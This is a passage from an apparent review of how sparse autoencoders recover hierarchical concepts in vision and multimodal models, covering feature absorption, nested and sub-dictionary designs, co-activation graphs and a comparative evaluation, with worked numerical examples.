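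A dictionary with two entries can describe these animals perfectly in two ways. The first has "dog" at (1, 0) and the breed difference at (0, 1), so a labrador needs both features, each with strength 1. The second has "dog" at (1, 0) and "labrador" at (0.71, 0.71), so a labrador needs only the "labrador" feature, with strength 1.41, and "dog" stays at zero.

Sparsity favours the second dictionary. If only one feature may be active, the first dictionary has an error of 1 on every labrador and the second has none. The older penalty is also lower for the second, since the strengths add up to 1.41 instead of 2. A larger $k$ doesn't remove this advantage, because a photograph also contains things like grass, a lead and a person's hand, and describing the labrador with one feature leaves another active feature for one of these.

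In absorption, a "labrador" feature takes over part of "dog", leaving the "dog" feature to respond to dogs other than labradors. Someone who studies the images that activate "dog" most strongly would probably not notice the exception. This is a serious fault for a hierarchy, because the parent should be active whenever the child is. But the "labrador" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "dog", so the directions still reflect the relation even though the activations no longer do.

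A larger dictionary can also split a concept. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which several specialised features replaced a single general one as the dictionary grew. The autoencoder may then have features for individual dog breeds but none for dogs in general.

### Nesting the number of active features

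Zaigrajew and colleagues keep the basic autoencoder but train it at several levels of sparsity at once. They take the encoder's scores for an image and apply top-k repeatedly, doubling $k$ each time until it reaches the size of the dictionary. Each $k_i$ gives its own reconstruction $\hat x_i$, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|x-\hat x_i\|^2.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all 1 or highest for the smallest $k$. Each level keeps all the features chosen at the previous, smaller level. The researchers expect the small levels to capture coarse concepts and the large ones to add detail.

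The loss does not ensure this. The strongest feature for a labrador may be "labrador", while the strongest for another dog is "dog". In the example above, the absorbing dictionary has no error at $k=1$ or $k=2$, while the other dictionary has an error of 1 at $k=1$. Nested sparsity therefore preserves the incentive for absorption and may strengthen it, because it rewards describing every image well with very few features.

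The design improves reconstruction. These are some of the results for CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs, with a dictionary eight times the size of the embedding.

| Autoencoder | Features at zero | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\lambda=0.001$ | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Top-k, $k=64$ | 95.0% | 17.2% |
| Top-k, $k=256$ | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Nested sparsity, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% |
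| Nested sparsity, more weight on small $k$ | 82.9% | 0.7% |

With equal weights, nested sparsity matches the penalty version's reconstruction while using far fewer features. Neither nested sparsity nor top-k with $k=256$ is clearly better, because one reconstructs better and the other is sparser. In a dictionary of 6,144 features, a 17% activation rate still leaves about 1,050 features active for a single image, too many to read as an explanation. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched features with words and verified more than 120 concepts, a small fraction of the features in any of their dictionaries.

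### Nesting the dictionary

Bussmann and colleagues (2025) nest the dictionary itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues call their own design a Matryoshka autoencoder, after the Russian dolls, and Bussmann and colleagues use the same name for this one, so papers often treat the two as the same thing. In the second design, the first $m_1$ features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the whole dictionary:

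$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big\|x-b-\sum_{j\le m_i}z_j w_j\Big\|^2,\qquad m_1<m_2<\dots<m_L.$$

This changes the incentive. Suppose "dog" is the first entry and the breed feature is the second. At the first level, only "dog" can help reconstruct a labrador. If it is active, it reconstructs half of the labrador's description and the error is 1. If it is inactive, the error is 2, the squared length of (1, 1). The table compares the total errors for a labrador under the three kinds of training.

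| Training | "Dog" active with a breed feature | "Dog" silent, "labrador" alone |
|---|---|---|
| One active feature | 1 | 0 |
| Nested sparsity, one and then two active features | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Nested dictionary, first entry and then both | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 |

Only the nested dictionary penalizes "dog" for failing to activate when "labrador" does, and only if the two features are in different groups. If both enter the dictionary at the same level, every term of the loss includes either both or neither, so absorption still lowers the loss. The groups are often large. One CLIP autoencoder with 8,192 features, described below, has six groups, of which the first has about 66 features and the last about 4,450. An "animal" feature in the first group is fairly well protected, but a feature in the last group can still be absorbed by a related one in the same group.

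A feature's position in the dictionary also indicates only its level, not which broader feature it belongs under. It may suggest that feature 40 is more general than feature 5,000, but that could be true of "vehicle" and "labrador", even though a labrador is not a kind of vehicle. The first version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), by Pach and colleagues, reported that features learned from CLIP aligned well with the iNaturalist taxonomy of species. The abstract of the later version no longer makes that claim, which is a reason not to rely on it.

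### A parent that switches on its own sub-dictionary

Muchane and colleagues, a group that includes Park, build the parent relation into the autoencoder. A top level works like an ordinary top-k autoencoder. Each of its features also has a small autoencoder of its own, which works in a space with few dimensions and runs only when that feature is active. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\Big(z_j d_j+\Pi_j^{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j(\Pi_j^{\text{down}}x)\Big).$$

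Here $d_j$ is the direction of parent $j$. The matrix $\Pi_j^{\text{down}}$ maps the activation into the parent's small space, $\mathrm{SAE}_j$ selects a single child there, and $\Pi_j^{\text{up}}$ maps the child back. A corgi is represented by the vector for "dog" plus a vector for "corgi, given that it is a dog", as in Park's geometry. The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, which encourages the parents to be meaningful without their children. Two smaller terms encourage sparsity and discourage redundancy among the parents.

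In this design, a child can't be active without its parent, but a separate "labrador" feature could still appear at the top level, next to "dog", and absorb it. In the example, representing a labrador with "dog" and a breed child adds 0.1 to the loss, because the top level alone misses the breed, while a top-level "labrador" feature adds nothing. The redundancy term wouldn't prevent this, because it requires each feature's encoder not to respond to the decoder directions of the others, and an encoder for "dog" that subtracts the breed component meets that requirement perfectly. The main deterrent is the limited space in the relatively small top-level dictionary.

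The architecture also assumes that concepts have two levels, that each child has one parent, and that only one child per parent can be active at a time. The last assumption suits breeds, since few dogs are both labrador and corgi. It works less well for a labrador that is also a police dog, because "labrador" and "police dog" would both be children of "dog" and could not both be active.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on text only, using 1 billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia articles in several languages. Each parent had 16 or 64 children. At every dictionary size they tried, the design explained more variance than an ordinary top-k autoencoder, and the language model predicted text better with its reconstructed activations. The extra computation is small because most sub-dictionaries are inactive. For example, with 4,096 parents, 16 children each and 32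 parents active, the autoencoder scores only 512 of the 65,536 children.

The main example is a parent feature for marriage, which responds to English words and to "svadba" and "shaadi", the Serbian and Hindi words for a wedding. Its children include divorce and engagement. Both are related to marriage, but a divorce isn't a kind of marriage. The architecture guarantees that the parent is active whenever the child is, but not that the child's concept is a kind of the parent's.

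### Removing the parent before looking for the child

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) uses an encoder that chooses features one at a time, whereas an ordinary encoder compares the whole activation with all features at once. The search method is matching pursuit, which HCEP adapts, but here the dictionary is learned from data.

For the labrador at (1, 1), subtracting "dog" leaves (0, 1), which the breed feature matches exactly, so the child's direction only has to contain its difference from the parent. In an ordinary encoder, a child that shares much of its parent's direction would compete with the parent for a place among the top $k$. The order in which features are chosen may also run from general to specific.

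Matching pursuit chooses the best match first, which may not be the most general concept. If an activation points in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the dictionary has a "labrador" entry with that direction, that entry removes the whole activation in one step and "dog" is never selected. In a photograph of a small dog in a large field, the first choice might be "grass". Matching pursuit allows a parent and child concept to share an activation, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require them to.

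### A second autoencoder for the dictionary

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, train one autoencoder on a multimodal language model's activations, then look for the hierarchy by training a second on the decoder directions of the first. If the first autoencoder has directions for "truck" and "jeep", the second may be able to describe both with a single "vehicle" feature.

Each direction $w_j$ is a list of numbers of the same length as an activation, so the second autoencoder can process it in the same way. The joint loss is

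$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_x\big[\mathcal L_1(x)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|w_j-\hat w_j\|^2+\lambda\,\|z^{(2)}_j\|_1\Big).$$

$\mathcal L_1$ is the usual loss of the first autoencoder, $z^{(2)}_j$ contains the second autoencoder's feature strengths for $w_j$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. The parent of feature $j$ is the second-level feature with the greatest strength on $w_j$. The two autoencoders are trained together, so the second also affects which directions the first learns.

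This approach can work despite absorption. If "labrador" and "corgi" have both absorbed "dog", their directions in a three-dimensional version of the example are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). They may never be active together, and "dog" may be inactive for both breeds, but their cosine similarity is 0.5 because they share the same "dog" component. In a dictionary without absorption, the breed features could be pure differences, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their similarity is 0, so the second autoencoder has no basis for grouping them. The cascade therefore works best on dictionaries with absorption, which nested training tries to avoid.

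Zhao and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for preferring it. One concerns stacked autoencoders, in which the second level compresses the first level's feature strengths for each input. If the first level has 6 active features and the second only 2, the second can't preserve every possible combination. With 20,000 features at each level, there are about $9\times10^{22}$ ways to choose six but only $2\times10^8$ ways to choose two. Varying the strengths of the two can't make up the difference unless the decoder is extremely sensitive to small changes in them. The proof is sound, but it requires the higher level to reconstruct every detail, whereas a level that represents "dog" is supposed to lose the breed.

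Their argument against nested dictionaries is weaker. An early feature in a nested dictionary is used in the reconstruction at every later level, so a bad one worsens all of them. To compare the designs, they count each error only once and prove that the cascade's error is at most that of the nested dictionary. But they assume that the bad features in the nested dictionary have nothing in common with any correct concept, which gives each the maximum error of 2. They also assume that the cascade has no more errors than the nested dictionary, and each of those can be anything up to 2, so the assumptions already guarantee the result.

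### What the cascade's scores measure

The experiments used Qwen3-VL 4B, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA 1.5 13B. The activations for the first two came from the vision encoder, so only the LLaVA results concern the language model.

To score a hierarchy, Zhao and colleagues first give each feature an average image. They take the embeddings of many photographs from a separate vision model and average them, with more weight on photographs where the feature is more active. If $R_u$ is the average for feature $u$, the score of a parent with $m$ children is the mean cosine similarity between all pairs of children:

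$$\mathrm{HMS}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<v}\cos(R_u,R_v).$$

The researchers then averaged over all parents with at least two children. In their own grouping, the cascade scored highest for all three models on all four image collections. The other designs have no second level of this kind, so the researchers built groups for them from co-activation, which could put those designs at a disadvantage. In a further test, they discarded all groups and applied the same clustering algorithm to every dictionary's directions.

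| Model | Photographs | Nested dictionary | Cascade | Nested dictionary, same clustering | Cascade, same clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | ImageNet | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.175 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-VL | COCO | 0.461 | 0.980 | 0.706 | 0.933 |
| Gemma 3 | ImageNet | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.201 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 | COCO | 0.702 | 0.891 | 0.787 | 0.852 |

The cascade stays ahead, which is good evidence that its directions fall into more coherent groups. The other designs' scores depend a lot on the grouping method. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the nested dictionary fell from 0.584 to 0.175, while the JumpReLU autoencoder, which has no hierarchy, rose from 0.076 to 0.572. The nested dictionary's fall would make sense if its later features are pure differences, as in the breed example, but its score rose on COCO, so that can't be the whole explanation.

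An ordinary clustering algorithm could also replace the second autoencoder. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, this gave 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the full design. Blocking each autoencoder's influence on the other gave 0.63, and stacking gave 0.33.

The larger problem is that the score measures whether siblings are alike, not whether the parent is more general than its children. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't penalise duplicates. Two features that both mean "labrador" would get a perfect score. For Qwen3-VL, the median parent scored 1.000 on both ImageNet and COCO, which means the children's average images were practically identical in about half of the groups. Distinct concepts such as truck and jeep should not be that similar, so these children are more likely to be copies of each other, or features so unspecific that they average over much the same photographs. Joint training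 could encourage copies, because the second autoencoder's error falls when the first one's directions become more alike.

The groups also leave out much of the dictionary. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the 162 parents with at least two children covered about 11,300 of 20,000 features. Half of these parents had no more than four children, but one had 763, and the average gives it the same weight as a parent with two. Zhao and colleagues also steered the model's answers with whole groups of features, which tests whether the groups are useful for steering but not whether their features are correctly ordered into parents and children.

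### From co-activation to a graph

Nested training produces a list of features but doesn't link general features to the more specific ones under them. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) infer these links from which features are active together. Their autoencoder has a nested dictionary of 8,192 features and takes CLIP's vectors for single image patches as input. On average, 12 features are active per patch. They trained it on about 2 billion patches, and it explains about 73% of the variance in the patch vectors.

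Working with patches avoids some false relations. Cows often stand in fields, so "cow" and "field" would often be active for the same image, but a cow and the field around it usually occupy different patches. Before training, the researchers also average each patch's vector with those of similar patches, which makes the features less noisy. They find similar patches using a small network trained to imitate another image encoder, DINO, so some of the resulting structure may come from DINO instead of CLIP.

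For every pair of features $i$ and $j$, they compute the probability that $i$ is active when $j$ is, giving more weight to patches where $j$ is strong:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p:\,i,j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\,j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}.$$

$A_{jp}$ is the strength of feature $j$ on patch $p$. If $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$.

Suppose "labrador" is active on 1,000 patches, and "dog" is also active on 900 of them. The strength of "labrador" averages 2 on these 900 patches and 0.5 on the other 100. Then

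$$C_{\text{dog},\text{labrador}}=\frac{900\times2}{900\times2+100\times0.5}=\frac{1800}{1850}\approx0.97,$$

so "dog" is a parent of "labrador". The plain proportion would be 0.90, but the exceptions count for less because "labrador" is barely active on them. In the other direction, suppose "dog" is active on 10,000 patches with equal strength. "Labrador" is active on 900 of these, which gives 0.09, and no arrow runs from "labrador" to "dog". The direction of an arrow thus comes from the difference in frequency between the two features.

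Absorption could remove the arrow in this example. If "dog" did not activate on half of the labrador patches, and "labrador" activated equally strongly on all of them, the probability would be 0.5, which is too low to keep the arrow.

If "animal" is active on 950 of the labrador patches, it becomes a parent of "labrador" too. If "animal" is also a parent of "dog", the arrow from "animal" to "labrador" is a shortcut, which Grandien and colleagues leave out. Such shortcuts can be pruned by deleting every arrow whose child can still be reached from its parent by a longer path. Wittenmayer and colleagues describe only a threshold that removes weak arrows, so a feature in their graph may be linked to both its parent and its grandparent.

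Pruning requires a graph without loops, which the threshold can't guarantee. If two features are each active on 1,000 patches, share 800 of them, and have even strengths, they will be parents of each other, with a probability of 0.80 in both directions. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that loops are unusual in practice. A very common feature, such as one active on 80% of all patches, will also pass the threshold as a parent of almost any other feature, even an unrelated one. Comparing each probability with how often the parent is active overall would reveal this.

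The threshold of 0.75 was chosen by inspecting the results and taking the lowest value that avoided wrong child concepts. Parts also count as children, so "turtle shell" can come under "turtle" alongside "leatherback turtle". Co-activation can't distinguish parts from kinds, and the graph doesn't label which is which.

### Naming the nodes

One way to name a feature is to find the word whose CLIP text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. This works for the first group of features but often fails for later ones, because nested training leaves them representing only how they differ from their parents. For example, the direction that should mean "baked potato" was closest to "Inspiron", a line of laptops.

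Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' directions before looking for a name. In simplified form, the vector for feature $j$ is

$$v_j=b+w_j+\sum_{i\text{ parent of }j}w_i,$$

where $b$ is the decoder's constant vector. In practice they also weight the directions by how active the features usually are and by the strength of the link. With "potatoes" added, the feature gets the name "baked potato". The candidate names come from lists of common words, concrete words and phrases, and frequent terms in image captions. Each candidate appears in several phrases, so that a feature can get a verb or an adjective as its name as well as a noun.

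To test the names, the researchers took the ten strongest features for photographs from COCO and asked GPT-5 mini whether each named concept was in the picture. The features' names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than random names from the same dictionary. The gain was 26.2 points for the design of Zaigrajew and colleagues and 20.4 for another CLIP autoencoder. The three systems also differ in vocabulary, training and the use of patches, so we can't tell from these gains how much the parents contributed.

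Adding parents pulls the child's name towards the parent's, which makes the hierarchy look more convincing when people judge it by its labels. For example, "baked potato" looks right under "potatoes" partly because the method introduced "potato" into the child's name. Judging the arrows from images avoids this problem.

### Do people accept the arrows?

Wittenmayer and colleagues showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the three images that most strongly activated each of two features, with the active regions highlighted, and asked how well the two concepts were related on a scale from 1 to 5. The study included 990 pairs joined by arrows in the graph and 110 random pairs, with five workers per question. Workers rated most of the pairs joined by arrows "mostly" or "fully" related.

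The random pairs are of limited use as a comparison because the researchers excluded everyone who rated any of them above 3. This was meant to remove people who had misunderstood the task or clicked at random, but it also capped the random pairs' ratings at 3, so the difference between real and random pairs is partly built in. The question also doesn't test which concept is the parent. Workers could reasonably rate labrador and corgi as closely related, although neither is the other's parent.

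To check the direction of the graph's links, the researchers showed a language model, GPT-5.5, the five images that most strongly activated each feature in 1,000 linked pairs. The model judged that both features showed a consistent concept in 727 pairs, and that 376 of these had a clear parent and child. It agreed with the graph's direction in 300 of those 376 pairs (79.8%).

That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it covers only a minority of the arrows. In nearly half of the consistent pairs (351 of 727), the judge found no clear parent-child relation in either direction, even though its instructions allowed parts as well as kinds. Counting those pairs, it confirmed 41% of the arrows between consistent features. Some of the others may be correct, since five images are few for recognising a concept as broad as "animal". Many probably link concepts that only occur in the same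 places, which is all co-activation can detect.

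## How good are the hierarchies that sparse autoencoders recover?

The designers of these autoencoders each used their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues trained six designs on the same data and scored them with the same seven measures. Five were an ordinary top-k autoencoder, nested sparsity, nested dictionaries, matching pursuit, and the design of Muchane and colleagues, in which each parent has its own sub-dictionary. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into groups and penalises activity less in the smaller groups so that they can hold more general features.

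Grandien and colleagues took their training images from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They used three kinds of vectors: image embeddings from CLIP, image embeddings from DINOv2, and the activations of image tokens at layer 26 of 35 in Gemma 4 E2B, a small multimodal language model. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features, and at most 64 could be active at once.

### Seven requirements

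At a minimum, people should be able to tell what each feature stands for. As a stand-in for human judgement, Grandien and colleagues use the monosemanticity score $s_m$, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of images, with more weight on images where the feature is strong. A feature for labradors should score higher than a feature for animals, because labradors look more alike.

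Two requirements concern the arrows of the graph. A child should be more specific than its parent, which the researchers judge by whether its monosemanticity score is higher. Children of the same parent should also resemble each other, which the researchers measure by the cosine similarity between their average images.

The other four requirements concern what happens on individual images. If $a_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$ on image $x$, activation implication is the probability that the parent $p$ is active when its child $c$ is:

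$$s_{ai}=P\big(a_p>0\mid a_c>0\big).$$

Activation dominance is the probability that the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active:

$$s_{ad}=P\big(a_p\ge a_c\mid a_p>0,\ a_c>0\big).$$

Refinement frequency is how often an active parent has at least one active child. Conditional correlation is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, over all images where at least one child is active:

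$$s_{cc}=\rho\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c}a_c\Big).$$

Grandien and colleagues expect dominance and correlation to hold on average, not for every image. For example, a photograph may clearly show a racket but not whether it is for tennis or squash.

### Six images

Suppose "dog" has two children, with these strengths on six images:

| Image | Dog | Labrador | Corgi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
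| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

"Labrador" is active on four images and "dog" is active on three of those, so activation implication for this pair is 3/4 = 0.75. "Dog" activates at least as strongly as "labrador" on two of the three images they share, so dominance is 2/3 = 0.67. "Dog" is active on five images, and at least one of its child concepts is active on four of those, so refinement frequency is 4/5 = 0.80.

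For conditional correlation, we leave out image 6, where no child is active. On the other five, the strengths of "dog" are 6, 5, 3, 0 and 4, and those of the strongest child are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 1. The rank correlation is −0.7, so "dog" tends to be weaker when its children are stronger. The correlation weakens only to −0.4 if we also leave out image 4, where "dog" is inactive.

Most of the designs don't produce arrows, so Grandien and colleagues added them using the co-activation method of Wittenmayer and colleagues, with a stricter threshold of 0.9. In the example, the weighted probability of "dog" given "labrador" is (2 + 3 + 5)/(2 + 3 + 5 + 7) = 0.59, so no arrow would connect them. Absorption therefore shows up mainly as missing arrows rather than as low implication scores. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports something similar in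 text models. None of the 7,067 absorbing features it found in 31 autoencoders lay below the parent they had absorbed. This follows almost by definition, because a feature that is active where its parent is inactive can't be contained in it.

### What the six designs produced

The researchers built each CLIP graph from 500,000 images and scored it on another 500,000. They removed very rare features, small isolated groups, and any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP embeddings.

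| Design | Features in graph | Parents | Children per parent | Features at third level or below | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 | 11% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 | 14% |
| Nested dictionary | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 | 11% |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 | 11% |
| Sub-dictionaries | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 | 11% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 6% |

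The ordinary autoencoder did surprisingly well. About a third of its features appeared in the graph, and they formed sensible groups, in which children were usually more specific than their parents and similar to each other. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found features, in autoencoders trained on DINOv2, that respond to several ImageNet classes under one WordNet concept. General features can evidently form without training for hierarchy. But in Grandien's comparison, the ordinary autoencoder's parents were often active without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent.

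EWG-SAE was no better than the ordinary design and often slightly worse. The nested dictionary had better co-activation, but most of its features were abstract, and its child features were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance.

Nested sparsity produced by far the deepest graph, and its parents and children were active together more often. But many of its sibling features overlap heavily. Grandien and colleagues divided the number of images where two siblings are both active by the number where at least one is. This ratio averaged 0.32 for nested sparsity and 0.02 for the ordinary autoencoder. About 1,700 features in the nested-sparsity autoencoder had a ratio above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

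Near-copies of features can also make a graph deeper than it should be. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 images and a near-copy is active on 800 of them, with even strengths. The probability of the feature given the copy is 1.0, while the probability of the copy given the feature is 0.8, so the copy becomes a child even though it represents the same concept. This may have happened here, because monosemanticity rose clearly from the first level to the second but hardly at all below that. The evidence for two levels is therefore much better than for five or six.

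The architecture of the sub-dictionary design requires consistent co-activation, but the child features had little meaning. Their monosemanticity scores were close to the score for randomly chosen images, and almost none of them were more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to pictures of the environment and pollution, but the pictures that most strongly activated one of its children had no recognisable theme.

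Sibling similarity alone could hide this failure. The average images of any two features in this autoencoder had a similarity of about 0.85, close to the 0.86 for true siblings in ImageNet's hierarchy. The autoencoder's sibling features therefore look alike mainly because all its features do.

The results were broadly similar for DINOv2 and Gemma 4. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come more from how the autoencoders are trained than from the embeddings. The same CLIP embeddings gave 99 parents with one autoencoder design and 1,372 with another, so a graph's size and depth are poor evidence about the hierarchy in CLIP itself. The study also had no baseline from autoencoders trained on an untrained network.

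### When a strong child weakens its parent

In ordinary absorption, the parent does not activate at all. Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. "Dog" does this on images 1 to 3 in the example.

The geometry of the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose photographs of labradors have a strength of 3 along the "dog" direction and a strength $t$ along a perpendicular breed direction, with a higher $t$ when the breed is easier to see. If the dictionary has "dog" at (1, 0) and "labrador" at (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct every photograph with

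$$z_{\text{dog}}=3-t,\qquad z_{\text{labrador}}=\sqrt2\,t.$$

At $t=1$, the "dog" feature has a strength of 2 and "labrador" has 1.41. At $t=2$, "dog" falls to 1 and "labrador" rises to 2.83. The amount of dog in the photograph stays the same, but the "labrador" direction contains some "dog", so a stronger "labrador" leaves less for the "dog" feature to represent. At $t=3$, this process ends in hard absorption, with "dog" at 0.

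Soft absorption matters for steering and for explanations that rely on how strongly features activate. Ranking photographs by the strength of the "dog" feature would put the clearest labradors near the bottom. A test that checks only whether the parent feature is active would miss this.

The average conditional correlation was above zero for all the designs that produced a graph, but each design had many parents with a negative correlation. The nested designs reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one with no meaningful structure.

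Negative correlations are much better evidence of soft absorption than low positive ones. In a dictionary with a pure breed direction at (0, 1), "dog" would stay at 3 for every value of $t$, so its strength wouldn't depend on the child's. This dictionary would fail a test that requires a positive correlation, even though it has no absorption. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders, a child's strength is by default independent of its parent's as long as the parent is active, but users can make it scale with the parent's.

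Dominance has a similar problem, because a child can be stronger than its parent without having absorbed anything. In the geometry of Park and colleagues, the difference between a labrador and other dogs can be larger than the "dog" component.

### Swimming pools and billiards

In the nested-sparsity graph for CLIP, the children of a feature that Grandien and colleagues call "pool" include swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiards aren't kinds of the same thing, but English uses the word "pool" for both. The researchers attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captions.

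This explanation is plausible and shows how a hierarchy can be faithful to CLIP and still differ from WordNet, which lists the meanings of "pool" separately. But both objects are often flat, rectangular and blue or green, so appearance may have helped. It would be better evidence for the role of language if DINOv2, which learned without captions, kept them apart while CLIP grouped them. Grandien and colleagues don't report this comparison for "pool".

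Other groups are probably based on appearance. The same autoencoder puts angels under birds, most likely because of their wings and feathers. It also divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs, although an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Some groups in the graph are plainly bad. One parent, automatically labelled "asheville", responds mostly to birds flying against an open sky, and its children include pictures of the moon and plants.

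### Does the graph method favour some designs?

All the graphs except the sub-dictionary design's depend on co-activation, which can link unrelated concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a text model. A feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was also weakly active on political words such as "Republican", so a feature for political words appeared to be its child. Grandien's graphs could contain the same error because they count a parent as active at any strength above zero.

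Cao and colleagues propose an additional test. They train a probe to find the direction $d^*$ that best separates the child's activations from others, then compute

$$S=\min\big(d^{*\top}d_c,\ d^{*\top}d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the dictionary directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both directions help to represent the child's concept. The political feature failed this test, while two genuine refinements of the time feature passed.

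The graph method also puts the sub-dictionary design at a disadvantage. For the other designs, features without a suitable partner are excluded before scoring, so the ordinary autoencoder is scored on about 2,100 of its features. The sub-dictionary design is scored on all 6,137 of its features, including the worst ones. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to both.

For matching pursuit, the researchers also built a graph using masked cosine similarity, which contained about 500 features. Children were more specific than their parents in only 3% of the links, and parents were active in only 12% of the cases where a child was. Yet when both were active, the parent was at least as strong as the child 94% of the time. High dominance therefore doesn't indicate a meaningful hierarchy unless the features also pass the more basic tests.

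Matching pursuit could be defended on the grounds that it was designed to find a different kind of hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) requires the directions of different levels to be at right angles, but doesn't restrict how often two features are active together. A direction for "young animal", for example, could refine both "dog" and "cat". If it were active equally often with each, neither pair would reach the threshold of 0.9. This could explain the empty graph, but not the poor results with the other method. Cao and colleagues also found that matching pursuit had more absorption than an ordinary autoencoder in GPT-2 small, so its problems aren't limited to one way of building a graph.

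### Is monosemanticity a good measure of specificity?

Grandien and colleagues checked monosemanticity, their measure of specificity, on ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, and children scored higher than their parents in 94% of the links. This shows that the score usually falls as a category gets broader, but not that the score can be used to identify a category's correct parent.

Suppose photographs within the class "labrador" have an average similarity of 0.8, as do those within "teapot", while a labrador and a teapot have a similarity of 0.4. A parent containing equal numbers of both would score 0.6, so both children would count as more specific. A shuffled hierarchy could therefore score as well on this measure as the real one, or better, because mixing unrelated classes lowers the parent's score further. Sibling similarity would help to detect a shuffled hierarchy.

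With labelled images, researchers can compare features with known categories instead. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scores each feature separately on how high its concept lies in ImageNet's hierarchy and how well the feature captures that concept. A feature that responded only to labradors and teapots might look very general on the first score but should do badly on the second. However, a feature gets no credit for capturing a sensible concept that ImageNet leaves out.

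### What the designers could answer

Muchane and colleagues reported that meaningful hierarchies emerged in their sub-dictionary design, while Grandien and colleagues found almost none in a later version for images. Muchane and colleagues trained on a billion activations from text and showed examples from an autoencoder with about 16,000 parents, while the image version had 361. They also gave each set of 16 children a space of 4 dimensions, while the image version used 16. The design may need more data, more parents or fewer dimensions for each set of children.

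However, their evidence for the hierarchy was mostly examples, and they chose ones where the children were strongly active. In their tests on Gemma's vocabulary, most children had strengths close to zero. Grandien's method counts even these as active, which makes the design's co-activation look more meaningful than it is. The two findings are compatible because some children may be good refinements even if the typical child isn't.

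The user study by Wittenmayer and colleagues favours nested dictionaries, but it didn't test which concept was the parent, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the children weren't reliably more specific. Their autoencoder used image patches, while the CLIP autoencoders in the comparison used whole images. This difference may not explain the favourable result, because the Gemma 4 autoencoders also used patches and the nested dictionary did no better there.

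Zaigrajew and colleagues' nested-sparsity design did best overall, so they have the least to dispute. They could object that the comparison kept only the 64 strongest features, the smallest number used in training, although the design is meant to work with any number. The results may therefore not reflect how it behaves with more features active. Allowing more could reveal additional links between general and specific concepts, but could also add links based on weak activations that mean very little.

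## Do general concepts appear before specific ones as an input passes through the layers?

Researchers often expect recognition to run from coarse to fine, from "animal" to "dog" to "labrador". The expectation comes from research on human vision, where the order is disputed. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people are faster to confirm that a picture shows a dog than that it shows an animal or a labrador. They called this middle level the basic level. In later experiments that flashed photographs for a few hundredths of a second, people spotted an animal faster than they spotted a dog or a bird. The tasks may explain part of the conflict, because Rosch's participants had to match a picture with a word, and "dog" is the word people use most for dogs.

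A network could follow either order, or all the levels could become available together.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

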